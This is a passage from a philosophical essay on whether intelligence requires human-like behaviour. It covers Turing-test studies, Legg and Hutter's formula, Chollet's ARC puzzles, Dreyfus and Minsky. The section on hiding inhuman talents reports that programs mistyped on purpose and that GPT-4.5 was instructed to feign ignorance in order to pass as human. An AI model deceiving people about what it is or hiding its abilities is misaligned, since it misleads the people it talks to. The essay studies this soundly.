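If the two words appear independently, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If they appear together more often than chance would produce, the result is positive. When the program compares several candidates y for the same word x, it can leave out p(x) and the logarithm, since neither changes the ranking. It then only has to find the proportion of pages containing each y that also have x nearby. For example, "levied" appeared near "imposed" on about 0.2% of the pages containing "imposed", but near "believed" on only about 0.004% of the pages containing "believed", so the program correctly chose "imposed" as the synonym of "levied". It got 74% on a set of synonym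 questions from an English test on which foreign applicants to American colleges averaged 64.5%.

Turney then rewrote French's questions as searches, allowing himself one attempt at each so that he couldn't adjust the method until he liked the answer. For "Flugly" he searched for names and other words beginning with "Flu" near "actress", "accountant" and "bear", and converted the proportions to a scale from 1 to 10. The program rated Flugly 1 as a name for a film star, 2 for an accountant in a comedy and 10 for a teddy bear, the order French would have expected. As musical instruments, banana peels scored 1, radios 4 and coconut shells 10. Newly cut grass and freshly baked bread both scored 10 for their smell, and the ocean scored 7.

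These results look better than they are. The film star's score came from a single page, about a milk advertisement, on which "actress" happened to be near "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each scored 5 for smell only because Turney had made 5 the default when the program found no evidence either way. He also checked the ratings only with an informal survey.

French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, asked the program further questions. They also asked 26 American students to rate various descriptions of lawyers, and the students favoured slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks. The program ranked slimeballs last, just below bastards. Out of twenty men's and women's names, it rated John the best for both a father and a mother. The program didn't encode the fact that mothers are women, and pages that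 mention fathers tend to mention mothers too.

French and Labiouse added that a better program wouldn't help, because a well-informed judge would try her questions on it before the game and keep only those it answered unlike a person. This method is good for catching machines, but it selects questions only because people and the machine answer them differently. The judge could use it to catch a machine far more intelligent than she is. If anything, the method supports French's complaint that the game tests for being human.

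### What became of the prediction

French himself wavered over whether a machine could pass the Turing test. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (French, April 2012), he wondered whether a machine with access to recordings of everything a person had seen and heard might build up a similar network of associations. He mentioned another of his questions, in which people press their palms together, fold down their middle fingers, try to separate each of the other pairs of fingers, and find that the ring fingers won't part. He thought somebody had probably posted the result on the internet, or would after reading his article. By the time of *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (French, December 2012), he was convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because some odd fact about human bodies or minds would always trip it up.

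Language models have since passed a version of the game. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges play games of up to five minutes. One of the models was GPT-4.5, which had learned from an enormous amount of human writing but had never smelled bread or fallen off a bicycle. When the researchers told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old, judges chose it over the real person 73% of the time. They chose Weizenbaum's 1960s program only 23% of the time, so they were not simply guessing.

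This refutes the prediction for short conversations with ordinary judges. The judges in these experiments mostly made small talk, but French had in mind a more demanding judge with a long list of questions and a record of how people answer them.

A study of made-up words comes closer to what he described. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) used data from 60 Italian speakers who saw a real word, such as the Italian for "alcoholism", and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. Five language models did the same task. Their choices matched those of individual Italians between 48.5% and 58.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and only one result was clearly better than chance. The choices of fastText, a much simpler program that builds a word's meaning from the short strings of letters in it, matched 66.3% of the time. That is a good score,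 because the Italians often disagreed among themselves, typically splitting about 70 to 30. The language models did better on a second task, matching an invented word to one of two real ones.

With enough questions like these, a judge could probably have identified the five models, as French expected. All five date from 2025 or earlier, and four were trained mainly on English, so newer models may do better. But French's explanation for their failure looks doubtful, because FastText has no more experience of life than they do, yet it picked up some of the associations from text alone. The researchers suggest that the language models may have trouble because they process text in chunks, which can split the parts of a word that carry its associations. GPT-4o divides the invented word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe". If so, giving the model a body wouldn't fix the problem.

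The seagull story doesn't depend on any of this. If an engineer built a drone that flew exactly like a gull, the islanders would have to admit that a machine could pass their test, but bats would still fail it.

### Hiding inhuman talents

Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, objected that the imitation game calls for "an artificial con artist" instead of an artificial intelligence, because a machine that plays it must conceal anything it does better than a person. They reported that the winner of a competition based on the game sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed. Some judges in the same competition took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs.

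Experiments with GPT-4.5 support this. Jones and Bergen instructed it to keep most replies under five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, and not pretend to know much about the world. When they told it only to convince the judge that it was human, it won just 36% of its games. Judges were also right more often when they chose a player as the human because the player didn't know something. Jones and Bergen concluded that the game is basically a test of humanlikeness.

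Hayes and Ford also compared the search for artificial intelligence with the history of flight. For centuries, inventors gave their machines flapping wings and sometimes a beak. This was reasonable while nobody knew how birds stayed up, since any part of a bird might turn out to be essential. In Hayes and Ford's view, progress came when engineers stopped trying to build a bird. The Wright brothers treated lift, engine weight and control as separate problems and solved them with devices that no bird has, such as box kites and launching catapults. Experiments with artificial wings led to a theory of how air flows around them, which then helped people understand gulls' wings. Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound, but none can land on a branch, and Hayes and Ford wrote that none will ever pass "the Turing Test for flight".

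The Wright brothers did learn from birds, though they didn't try to make their aircraft look like birds. Wilbur wrote in 1900 that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings. Their approach is compatible with what Hayes and Ford recommend.

This history is better evidence about how to do research than about what "intelligence" means. A winemaker in Kent might produce a better sparkling wine by ignoring the methods used in Champagne, but it still wouldn't be champagne, because champagne has to come from that region. Someone could likewise agree that engineers should stop copying people, yet insist that what the engineers build won't be intelligence.

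### The argument step by step

To see whether intelligence is more like flight or more like champagne, it helps to set out the objection in full:

1. The clearest examples of intelligence we know are people.
2. The clearest examples of something can share features that are not part of it, as the islanders' only flyers all had beaks.
3. So the fact that our clearest examples behave like people does not show that behaving like a person is part of intelligence.
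4. Intelligence consists of abilities such as learning, reasoning and solving new problems.
5. Something could have those abilities without behaving like a person.
6. So behaving like a person is not part of intelligence.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they only remove a reason for believing the constitutive claim. Showing that the claim is false also requires an account of what intelligence consists of.

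With flight, we can do this. Roughly, a thing flies if it holds itself up and moves through the air by pushing air downwards. This excludes pebbles, which don't hold themselves up, and balloons, which float because they are lighter than the air around them. Gulls, bats, helicopters and jets all fit the description, which doesn't mention birds. There are awkward cases, such as gliders and flying squirrels, but nobody settles them by asking how much they look like birds. Because we already know what flying is, we can see at once that the third islander is wrong.

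A defender of the constitutive claim can point out that intelligence has no such agreed description. Comparing a person's jokes and blunders to a gull's beak assumes that they are inessential, which the argument was supposed to prove. If "intelligent" works like "champagne", the abilities listed in the fourth step are only part of what the word requires.

This is a fair criticism of the analogy as a proof. But the third islander was wrong about bats even though the islanders had no agreed description of flight. They also knew something about flying before they had a theory of it, or they could not have rejected the pebble and the balloon. Similarly, hardly anybody thinks that a machine becomes less intelligent when it stops making mistakes in arithmetic, or that the man with eyes on his knees is stupid because his preferences in clothing differ from ours. These judgments count against any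 version of the constitutive claim that includes people's habits and mistakes. They don't rule out a version limited to a few human traits, such as conversation or concern for others, but its defender would have to explain why those traits are more like wings than beaks.

French's own argument doesn't seem to help such a defender. He argued that our associations are so bound up with our thinking that no test can separate them, but that doesn't make them necessary for intelligence. A gull's wings are just as bound up with its flying, and a helicopter flies without them. French believed that any intelligence needs some network of unconscious, overlapping associations, because the boundaries of categories are too vague for a list of definitions to capture. He saw no reason why the network should resemble ours.

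### What a theory would have to supply

French thought that philosophers of artificial intelligence might need a theory of intelligence more than a test for it. He didn't offer such a theory, but he expected it to deal with abilities such as learning new concepts, adapting old ones, generalising and making analogies.

Such a theory would have to say what intelligent things do without mentioning people, or it would be another seagull test. It should fit most of the judgments we are already sure of, though it might correct a few. It should also allow for degrees of intelligence. French complained that the imitation game gives only a pass or a fail, whereas we think that dogs are more intelligent than sparrows and less intelligent than eight-year-old children. The theory should let us compare a dog with the visitor, even though they have very little in common.

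The theory should explain the human case too. People who can plan and reason also gossip, hum and forget names, and we would like to know which of these help them think and which merely come with having a human body and upbringing. Aerodynamics does this for gulls by explaining why the curve of the wing matters to flight and the colour of the beak doesn't.

Hayes and Ford thought that computer science already does for intelligence what aerodynamics does for flight, because its ideas apply to both brains and electronic machines. But those ideas also apply to a program that prints payslips. Aerodynamics likewise covers air flowing over a barn roof as well as over a wing, but engineers can use it to calculate how much lift a wing will produce, and so work out whether a new design will fly before building it. Computer science has no agreed measure of intelligence that would allow a similar prediction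 about a new program.

A successful theory might show, contrary to what French would like, that nothing can learn and plan well without some trait we now consider typically human, such as curiosity or getting bored. Similarly, engineers might have discovered that only feathered wings work. The third islander would then have been right that everything that flies has feathers, but still wrong to believe it just because gulls have them.

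## Definitions of intelligence that do not mention people

Many computer scientists would begin the theory French asked for by saying that intelligent things achieve goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes the computer scientist John McCarthy, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

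A goal-achievement definition like this offers a reply to Desmond and Haslam, who think that only the human point of view unites the abilities we call intelligence. By their own account, our ancestors' various defences against leopards were alike at least in that they worked. Whether a method works doesn't depend on the observer's point of view, and an octopus can also find methods that work.

McCarthy's phrase is still vague about which goals count. Bacteria are very good at surviving and multiplying, and Legg and Hutter remark that they might be the most intelligent life on Earth if that were the measure of success. Anyone who uses a goal-achievement definition against the constitutive claim has to specify the goals without making human behaviour the standard again.

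### Acting humanly and acting rationally

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, sorts definitions of artificial intelligence by whether the aim is to build something that thinks or something that acts, and by whether the standard of success is what people do or an ideal that Russell and Norvig call rationality. The four possible aims are thinking humanly, acting humanly, thinking rationally and acting rationally.

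Turing's imitation game tests whether a machine acts like a person. Russell and Norvig prefer to define intelligence as acting rationally. Their rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best on a stated measure of performance, given what it has perceived so far and what it already knew.

The standards of acting humanly and acting rationally usually call for the same behavior, because people usually act sensibly. But on puzzles like the four-card one, which many students get wrong, a machine built to act humanly should often make the students' mistake, while one built to act rationally should not.

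Acting rationally does not guarantee success. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and one who says no loses it. After a dozen rounds, any intelligent player is saying yes every time, unaware that the man will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live, but saying yes was still the intelligent choice. So a definition in terms of goals has to be based on how well an agent can be expected to do over many situations.

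Russell and Norvig chose the rational standard as an aim for a field of engineering, partly because it is general and mathematically precise. Their choice doesn't settle what "intelligent" means. But if someone can state that standard exactly without mentioning people, there is at least a clear rival to the concept that the constitutive claim describes.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning people. They started with psychologists' definitions of human intelligence, including one by Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, and looked for what these had in common. Nearly all describe an individual who learns and adapts well enough to succeed at something in surroundings he or she doesn't fully know. So Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across "a wide range of environments".

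Legg and Hutter got the idea for their definition of intelligence from people, but the definition does not mention people, just as the Wright brothers could learn about flight from buzzards without building a buzzard. They treat reasoning, planning and the other abilities on psychologists' lists as ways to help an agent succeed, and allow that other abilities, including some that humans lack, might help as much.

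To make the definition exact, they imagine an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward takes the place of instructions, since not every agent understands language. It works like the treats we use to train a dog. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one. If they are badly biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess.

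The agent's score over all such environments is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent. It can be anything that gives a probability for each possible action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, which gives a probability for each observation and reward after any such history.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
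- K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that describes the environment on a chosen "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra digit in its shortest program halves the weight.
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment a computer could simulate.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

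K measures a string's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a very high K, because no program much shorter than the list will print it.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple explanations. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k is 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gives 58 when k is 5. Test-setters mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler.

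The formula gives sensible results in easy cases. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed scores higher, since it can learn simple patterns in almost any environment. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier. It considers every environment that fits its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general.

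Legg and Hutter weren't sure how people would score on their formula. They thought a person might not score very highly compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from the human senses. This shows that they are not using people as the standard, though a critic could count it against the formula, arguing that a good theory should agree with the judgments we are surest of.

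Their definition also leaves out how an agent gets its results. Legg and Hutter wrote that they "simply do not care" whether a successful machine uses a clever algorithm or, like Blockhead, an enormous table of stored answers. Anyone who agrees with Block that such a table is not intelligent will reject the definition, but that objection is not about whether intelligent things behave like people.

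A more awkward problem is that a score based on rewards depends on what an agent wants as well as what it can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that a very low score is just as hard to get as a very high one. The lowest possible score belongs to an agent exactly like AIXI except that it tries to get as little reward as it can. It is as capable as AIXI, but the formula ranks it below an agent that acts at random. The visitor from another planet might also score badly if its hosts set it puzzles and rewarded it with money when it wanted something else. A tester has to find out what the visitor cares about before drawing any conclusion from its failures.

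### How the weights can reverse a ranking

The formula adds up results from very different environments, so the weights matter a great deal. Suppose there are only two environments, A, which rewards mending ships, and B, which rewards human small talk. Let K be 2 for A and 5 for B, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real descriptions of either would take enormously long programs, but small numbers make the sums easier.) One person scores 0.2 at mending ships and 1.0 at small talk. The visitor scores 0.9 at mending ships and 0 at small talk.

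- The person gets 0.2/4 + 1.0/32 = 0.081.
- The visitor gets 0.9/4 + 0/32 = 0.225.

Now swap the two values of K, so that small talk has the shorter program:

- The person gets 0.2/32 + 1.0/4 = 0.256.
- The visitor gets 0.9/32 + 0/4 = 0.028.

Neither of them has changed, but the person now scores nine times as much as the visitor.

The values of K can change in this way because they depend on the reference machine, just as the length of a program depends on the programming language. A program that draws a circle takes one line in a language with a command for circles, and many more in a language that can only switch individual dots on and off. Someone could also design a language with a single command for making small talk.

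For many purposes, the choice of machine doesn't matter. Any general-purpose machine can run programs written for another if it has a translator, so changing machines never adds more than the translator's length to K. If the translator is 1,000 digits long and the shortest program for a film is 10 billion digits long, changing machines barely affects the film's complexity. But the formula uses K as an exponent. In the toy case, a three-digit change in each K multiplies one weight by eight, divides the other by eight and reverses the ranking.

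Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different reference machine could change which of two agents scored higher. They suggested using only very simple machines and expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. For the simple agents they had compared, they found the ranking fairly stable across natural choices of machine.

### Leike and Hutter's result

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter proved that any agent a computer could run, even one whose policy is to "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the right reference machine is chosen. With a different reference machine, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores close to zero.

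The proof about AIXI uses an environment that never again rewards any agent whose first action is the same as AIXI's, and gives the greatest possible reward to every other agent. Leike and Hutter call these outcomes hell and heaven. One can then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight and divides the remaining 1% among the others in the same proportions as before. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

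In the same way, a formula that never mentions people can make human-like behaviour count for almost everything, if someone chooses the machine with that in mind. One machine could give nearly all the weight to a world that forever rewards whoever answers a greeting with "Fine, thanks" and punishes everyone else. The visitor would then be close to the bottom of the scale, and a parrot might be close to the top. On another machine, the favoured answer could be a list of temperatures.

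Leike and Hutter also describe a machine on which every agent gets the same score, provided that only a fixed number of turns count. On this machine, every environment comes in many equally weighted versions that differ only in what each button does on each turn. Pressing the left button in half of the versions has the same results as pressing the right button in the other half, so every way of choosing buttons does equally well on average.

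Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on this measure are "entirely subjective". A natural machine might give more sensible results than these rigged ones, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. The mathematician Markus Müller looked for a way to average over all machines according to how easily each can imitate the others, and proved that no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short translator to run the programs of some standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

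Requiring short translators wouldn't exclude much. In the AIXI example, every ordinary environment keeps a hundredth of its former weight. Each extra digit in a program halves the environment's weight, so this is about the same as making each program seven digits longer.

A better reply is that a measure can depend on a choice without being worthless. Inflation figures depend on which goods statisticians put in the basket and how much weight they give each one. Giving saffron 99% of the weight would produce misleading figures, but people don't conclude from this that the cost of living is a matter of opinion. Statisticians include bread and rent because they want to know what households have to pay. Legg and Hutter cannot fully use this reply, because they wanted their weights to come from the theory of computation rather than from any particular culture or species.

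Some also dispute that simple environments should count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a K above 100, yet those with a K of 100 or less almost completely determine the score. It instead proposes a kind of election in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward in it. But there are many ways to count infinitely many votes, so someone has to choose one.

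Practical versions of the formula also involve a choice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the original definition non-anthropocentric. They estimate scores by testing agents on randomly generated programs, and they had to choose a programming language to generate them.

We can define intelligence without mentioning people, but the definition ranks agents only after someone has chosen the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no choice would be neutral. This doesn't support the constitutive claim, because the weights could be chosen to favour people's habits, the visitor's, or nobody's.

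### Chollet's case for the human range

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet argues that a useful measure of intelligence must specify a range of tasks and what the test-taker may know at the start, and that for now both should be based on human beings.

His first premise is that nothing can be good at every possible task. It rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which Holm and Banerjee (2024) also use in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines* to argue that there may be no truly universal intelligence. Suppose a light has flashed red, green, red, green, and an agent has to bet on the next colour. The next flash is red in one possible world and green in another. If both worlds count equally, every betting strategy wins half the time, even one that ignores the pattern. According to the theorem, any two methods likewise do equally well when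 averaged over all possible problems.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their formula, because the formula does not weight all environments equally. They are right, but this means that agents differ in intelligence under their formula only because the weights are unequal. Leike and Hutter's result is about those weights.

Chollet observes that even human intelligence is general only within limits. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They can pack flat shapes well, solid ones less well, and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. An intelligence test that covered all these tasks equally would not measure what we admire in a good navigator.

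Chollet chooses the human range because it is the one we can assess. We know roughly which problems people can solve, how much practice they need and what knowledge they start with. If a creature's problems had nothing in common with ours, we might not recognise a good solution to them. This explains which intelligence we can measure, but not whether intelligence exists outside the human range.

### Efficiency at learning

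Within the chosen range, Chollet doesn't measure how well a system performs. Its designers can always improve its performance by building in more knowledge or giving it more practice, and a program that has done nothing but play chess for the equivalent of thousands of years may be a slow learner. What he measures is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Leaving aside the averaging over tasks and courses of practice, the heart of his formula is

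efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (starting knowledge + experience).

All three quantities are measured by program length, relative to the shortest adequate solution to the task. Generalisation difficulty is the share of that solution beyond the simplest rule that would have been good enough during practice. It is zero if the test only repeats what the learner has practised. Starting knowledge is the share of the solution the learner had before it began. Experience is the amount of useful new information the learner receives while learning.

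Three hypothetical programs reach the same skill at a game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with 0.1 of prior knowledge and needs 0.2 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.2) = 2. The second also starts with 0.1 but needs 0.5 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The third needs only 0.1 of experience because its designers built half the solution into it, so its efficiency is also 0.6/(0.5 + 0.1) = 1.

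The full formula averages such results over all the tasks in the range, giving more weight to the tasks and skill levels we value more. Like Legg and Hutter's, it relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

Legg and Hutter object to including efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we wouldn't think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good objection to counting brain size, but Chollet measures efficiency by the knowledge and experience a system needs, and Legg and Hutter accept that their own formula rewards agents that learn quickly. They and Chollet disagree more seriously about built-in knowledge. A gigantic table of stored answers could score very well on Legg and Hutter's formula, but for Chollet it is an extreme version of the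 third program, with the whole solution built in.

### Puzzles for people

Chollet put these ideas into practice in a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small stock of ideas that people have from birth or develop very early. Examples are that objects persist, that some things pursue goals, and that shapes can be inside one another. If machines have this knowledge too, comparing them with people on these puzzles is fairer than on, say, a vocabulary test.

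The latest version, described in ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games played on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The designers left out letters, numbers and pictures of familiar things such as keys, and they don't use green to mean "go". They tested the games on people to make sure people could solve them. They also checked each game for novelty, and considered two games too alike if they found a single program that could play both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

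The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many moves a player needs compared with people new to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that counting moves shows how much experience of the game the player required. Thinking between moves doesn't count toward the score, so a player may reason for an hour or consider a thousand plans before making a move.

In these games, people set the range of problems, the permitted starting knowledge and the standard of good performance, but the score does not depend on playing as a person would. In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. By November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had already used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. According to Research & Development World, it used 51.7% fewer moves per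 level on average. A judge in Turing's game could use such efficiency to identify the machine, but in these games it can only help the machine's score.

The number of moves doesn't capture everything Chollet wanted to measure, since it leaves out what a model learned before the game began. The ARC Prize Foundation found signs of such learning with the earlier puzzles, which represent colours by numbers. Google's Gemini 3 correctly took 3 to be green and 6 to be magenta although its instructions hadn't mentioned the code, presumably because it had seen similar puzzles in training. This matters for measuring how efficiently a model learns, but not for deciding whether it has to play like a person.

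### Human problems and unhuman solutions

Tasks can be chosen because they matter to people without having to be solved the way people solve them. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large reward for a way to find a ship's longitude, because British sailors were drowning. Parliament defined success according to its own interests but did not restrict the method. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomers studying the moon, but the clockmaker John Harrison solved the problem with a very accurate watch.

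Chollet says that his puzzles measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", but "human-like" here refers to the range of problems and the starting knowledge. A machine could solve every puzzle without resembling a person in style, habits or mistakes.

Holm and Banerjee think that people rank themselves above other animals because they define intelligence by the tasks they care about. Dogs, for example, are far better than we are with sounds and smells. They want a less anthropocentric conception of intelligence, and compare the change to the discovery that the universe doesn't revolve around the Earth. They also say that any comparison requires deciding which tasks we care about. If so, their conception will still depend partly on human interests, since people will be doing the comparing, but it can avoid penalizing a dog or a machine for solving a problem in its own way.

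A defender of the constitutive claim might argue that any acceptable range of tasks must include some in which success means behaving like a person, such as the imitation game or answering a greeting in the customary way. If failing these tasks were enough to make a thing unintelligent, the visitor would not be intelligent. But the defender would have to explain why these tasks are compulsory when finding truffles by smell is not. Even tasks that seem thoroughly human often have a goal that something quite different can achieve, as when a dog comforts a grieving child without speaking.

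The concept could involve people in a more modest way. Someone could extend Curry's core meaning of the word to animals and machines, and say that "intelligent" always means good at problems that matter to people. "Edible" works in a similar way. When we call a mushroom edible, we normally mean that people can eat it, whether or not slugs can, and we don't mean that it resembles a person. On this account, the visitor could likewise be intelligent without resembling a person, as long as it can prove theorems and mend ships, which people also want to do.

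This modest view would exclude a creature that solved extremely hard problems no human could understand or care about. Legg and Hutter's formula could in principle give it a high score, depending on the reference machine. Chollet's measure covers only a human range of tasks, so it could not assess the creature's main talent. There is real disagreement about whether to call such a creature intelligent, but it is about which problems count, not whether the creature behaves like a person.

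## Whether any intelligence would have to behave like us

Tuna, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all have streamlined bodies because water slows other shapes more, though the definition of "fast swimmer" doesn't mention body shape. Human-like behaviour might be related to intelligence in the same way. Legg and Hutter could be right to leave people out of their definition of intelligence even if it turns out that nothing can reach difficult goals without behaving much as people do.

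The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky disagreed about almost everything in AI, but each gave an argument that could support the claim that any intelligence would have to behave like us. Dreyfus argued from what people need to manage everyday situations, and Minsky argued from the limits that every problem-solver faces.

### Dreyfus on bodies and needs

Dreyfus criticised the AI research of the 1960s in *What Computers Can't Do*. Most programs then applied explicit rules to explicit facts. He thought people don't even recognise things that way, because an expectation about the whole comes first and gives the details their meaning. We don't identify a melody by adding up its notes, since how each note sounds depends partly on the melody. Someone who sips milk expecting water at first tastes something disgusting that seems like neither, and recognises the flavour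 only when she thinks of milk.

Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus held that these expectations belong to the body. To feel that a cloth is silk, a person has to move her hand in a certain way and expect a certain feel. She can also transfer such skills, recognising a rough surface with her hands, feet or eyes. Dreyfus thought a computer without a body would have to compare a list of features for each sense.

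He then asked how people notice what is relevant, using an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A gambler reads in the newspaper that a jockey's mother died yesterday, and bets against the jockey's horse, which he would normally have backed. No one had classified this fact in advance as relevant to horse racing. A program that examined everything it knew about the jockey would also have to consider his second cousin's election as dogcatcher in another city, and would never finish. If it ignored such facts to save time, it would sometimes miss one that mattered. The gambler avoids both problems because he wants to win and knows what effort and grief are like, so he sees at once that the death could make him lose his usual bet.

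Dreyfus traced concerns like the gambler's to needs. The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had called hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain "parochial", because one could imagine an intelligent system with none of them. Dreyfus replied that our needs make some things matter to us more than others. He didn't think a programmer could replace these needs with a list of goals, since people often discover what they need only when they find it, as when a man falls in love with a particular woman he did not need beforehand.

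If Dreyfus is right, anything that copes intelligently with everyday life must have a body and needs. Later developments in computing have weakened this argument. He thought further progress towards a machine that could type what it heard was unlikely, but phones now do this, and language models without bodies can explain why a bereaved jockey might ride badly. Even if these programs rely on the concerns of the people whose writing they learned from, as a defender of Dreyfus could say, they can still pick out what is relevant without having needs of their own.

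Even if we accept the argument, it shows only that intelligence requires a body and needs, not necessarily human ones. Dreyfus himself described pattern recognition as a kind of intelligence that we share with animals. He also saw no reason in principle why someone couldn't build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were sufficiently like ours.

In one passage he does seem to require human purposes, saying that a Martian on Earth who shared none of them would find it hopeless to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. That is plausible if the Martian has to bet on horses, though a human would have the same trouble betting on Martian races. But if the Martian is looking for metal to mend its ship, it can judge what is relevant by its own purposes.

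### Minsky on aliens

Minsky argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments "very weak" but thought them worth setting out.

One argument starts from the limits on time, space and materials that every problem-solver faces. Suppose a scene has 50 features, each either present or absent. There are about a quadrillion combinations, so a creature that remembered only whole scenes would practically never see the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. It would do better to divide the scene into objects that stay the same while other things change. It would also need some idea of causes, to predict what its actions will do, and of goals, to decide how to spend its time.

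Minsky expected any intelligent alien to break hard problems into subgoals, describe things by their parts, represent causes, remember similar problems, ration scarce resources and plan before filling in details. He also expected it to be self-aware, so that it could look after its own welfare.

Minsky's other argument, which he called sparseness, is that very simple ideas have no close alternatives. With his student Daniel Bobrow, he examined the simplest Turing machines, which are idealised computers that follow a short table of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their data or repeated the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all kept making a string of symbols longer by one, which is a kind of counting. He concluded that any search through simple processes will soon come across counting, and that anything similar but not identical will be much more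 complicated.

Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. Suppose we decide that 139 and 145 are the same number. Subtracting 139 from both gives 0 = 6, so 4 + 5 is now 3. Mathematicians have uses for such systems, but a shepherd who counted this way couldn't tell a flock of nine from a flock of three. Since simple things tend to evolve first, Minsky expected aliens to have found our arithmetic. He also expected their languages to have something like nouns, verbs and clauses inside clauses, because a mind that can treat a whole thought as part of another can reuse the same machinery.

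The case for arithmetic is fairly good, although the search covered only one kind of simple machine. The case for grammar is much more speculative. Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every problem-solver uses subgoals. He also admitted that sparseness must fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in many ways.

Jokes, greetings and grief are complicated, so on Minsky's own principle we should expect an alien's manners to differ from ours even if its arithmetic doesn't. His arguments cover what human and alien engineers would need to exchange measurements or agree on a trade, but not what would make either of them pleasant to be with. Self-awareness is the item on his list closest to feeling, but a creature could look after itself without being embarrassed or fond of anyone.

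Minsky thought that intelligent things must have something in common. When an imaginary critic asks whether stones or storms might be intelligent in other ways, Minsky replies that we shouldn't call them intelligent unless we can name something they share with the things we already call intelligent. But the similarity he wanted was the ability to solve hard problems.

### The space of possible minds

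A bat finds a moth in the dark by listening for echoes of its own calls, while an owl listens for the sounds its prey makes. The philosopher Aaron Sloman thought that minds vary in this way too. His essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984) called for researchers from several disciplines to map the different kinds. He wanted to know what various creatures and machines can do, and which designs make those abilities possible. He rejected both a single line between things with minds and things without, and a smooth scale from one to the other. Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) takes Sloman's essay as a starting point.

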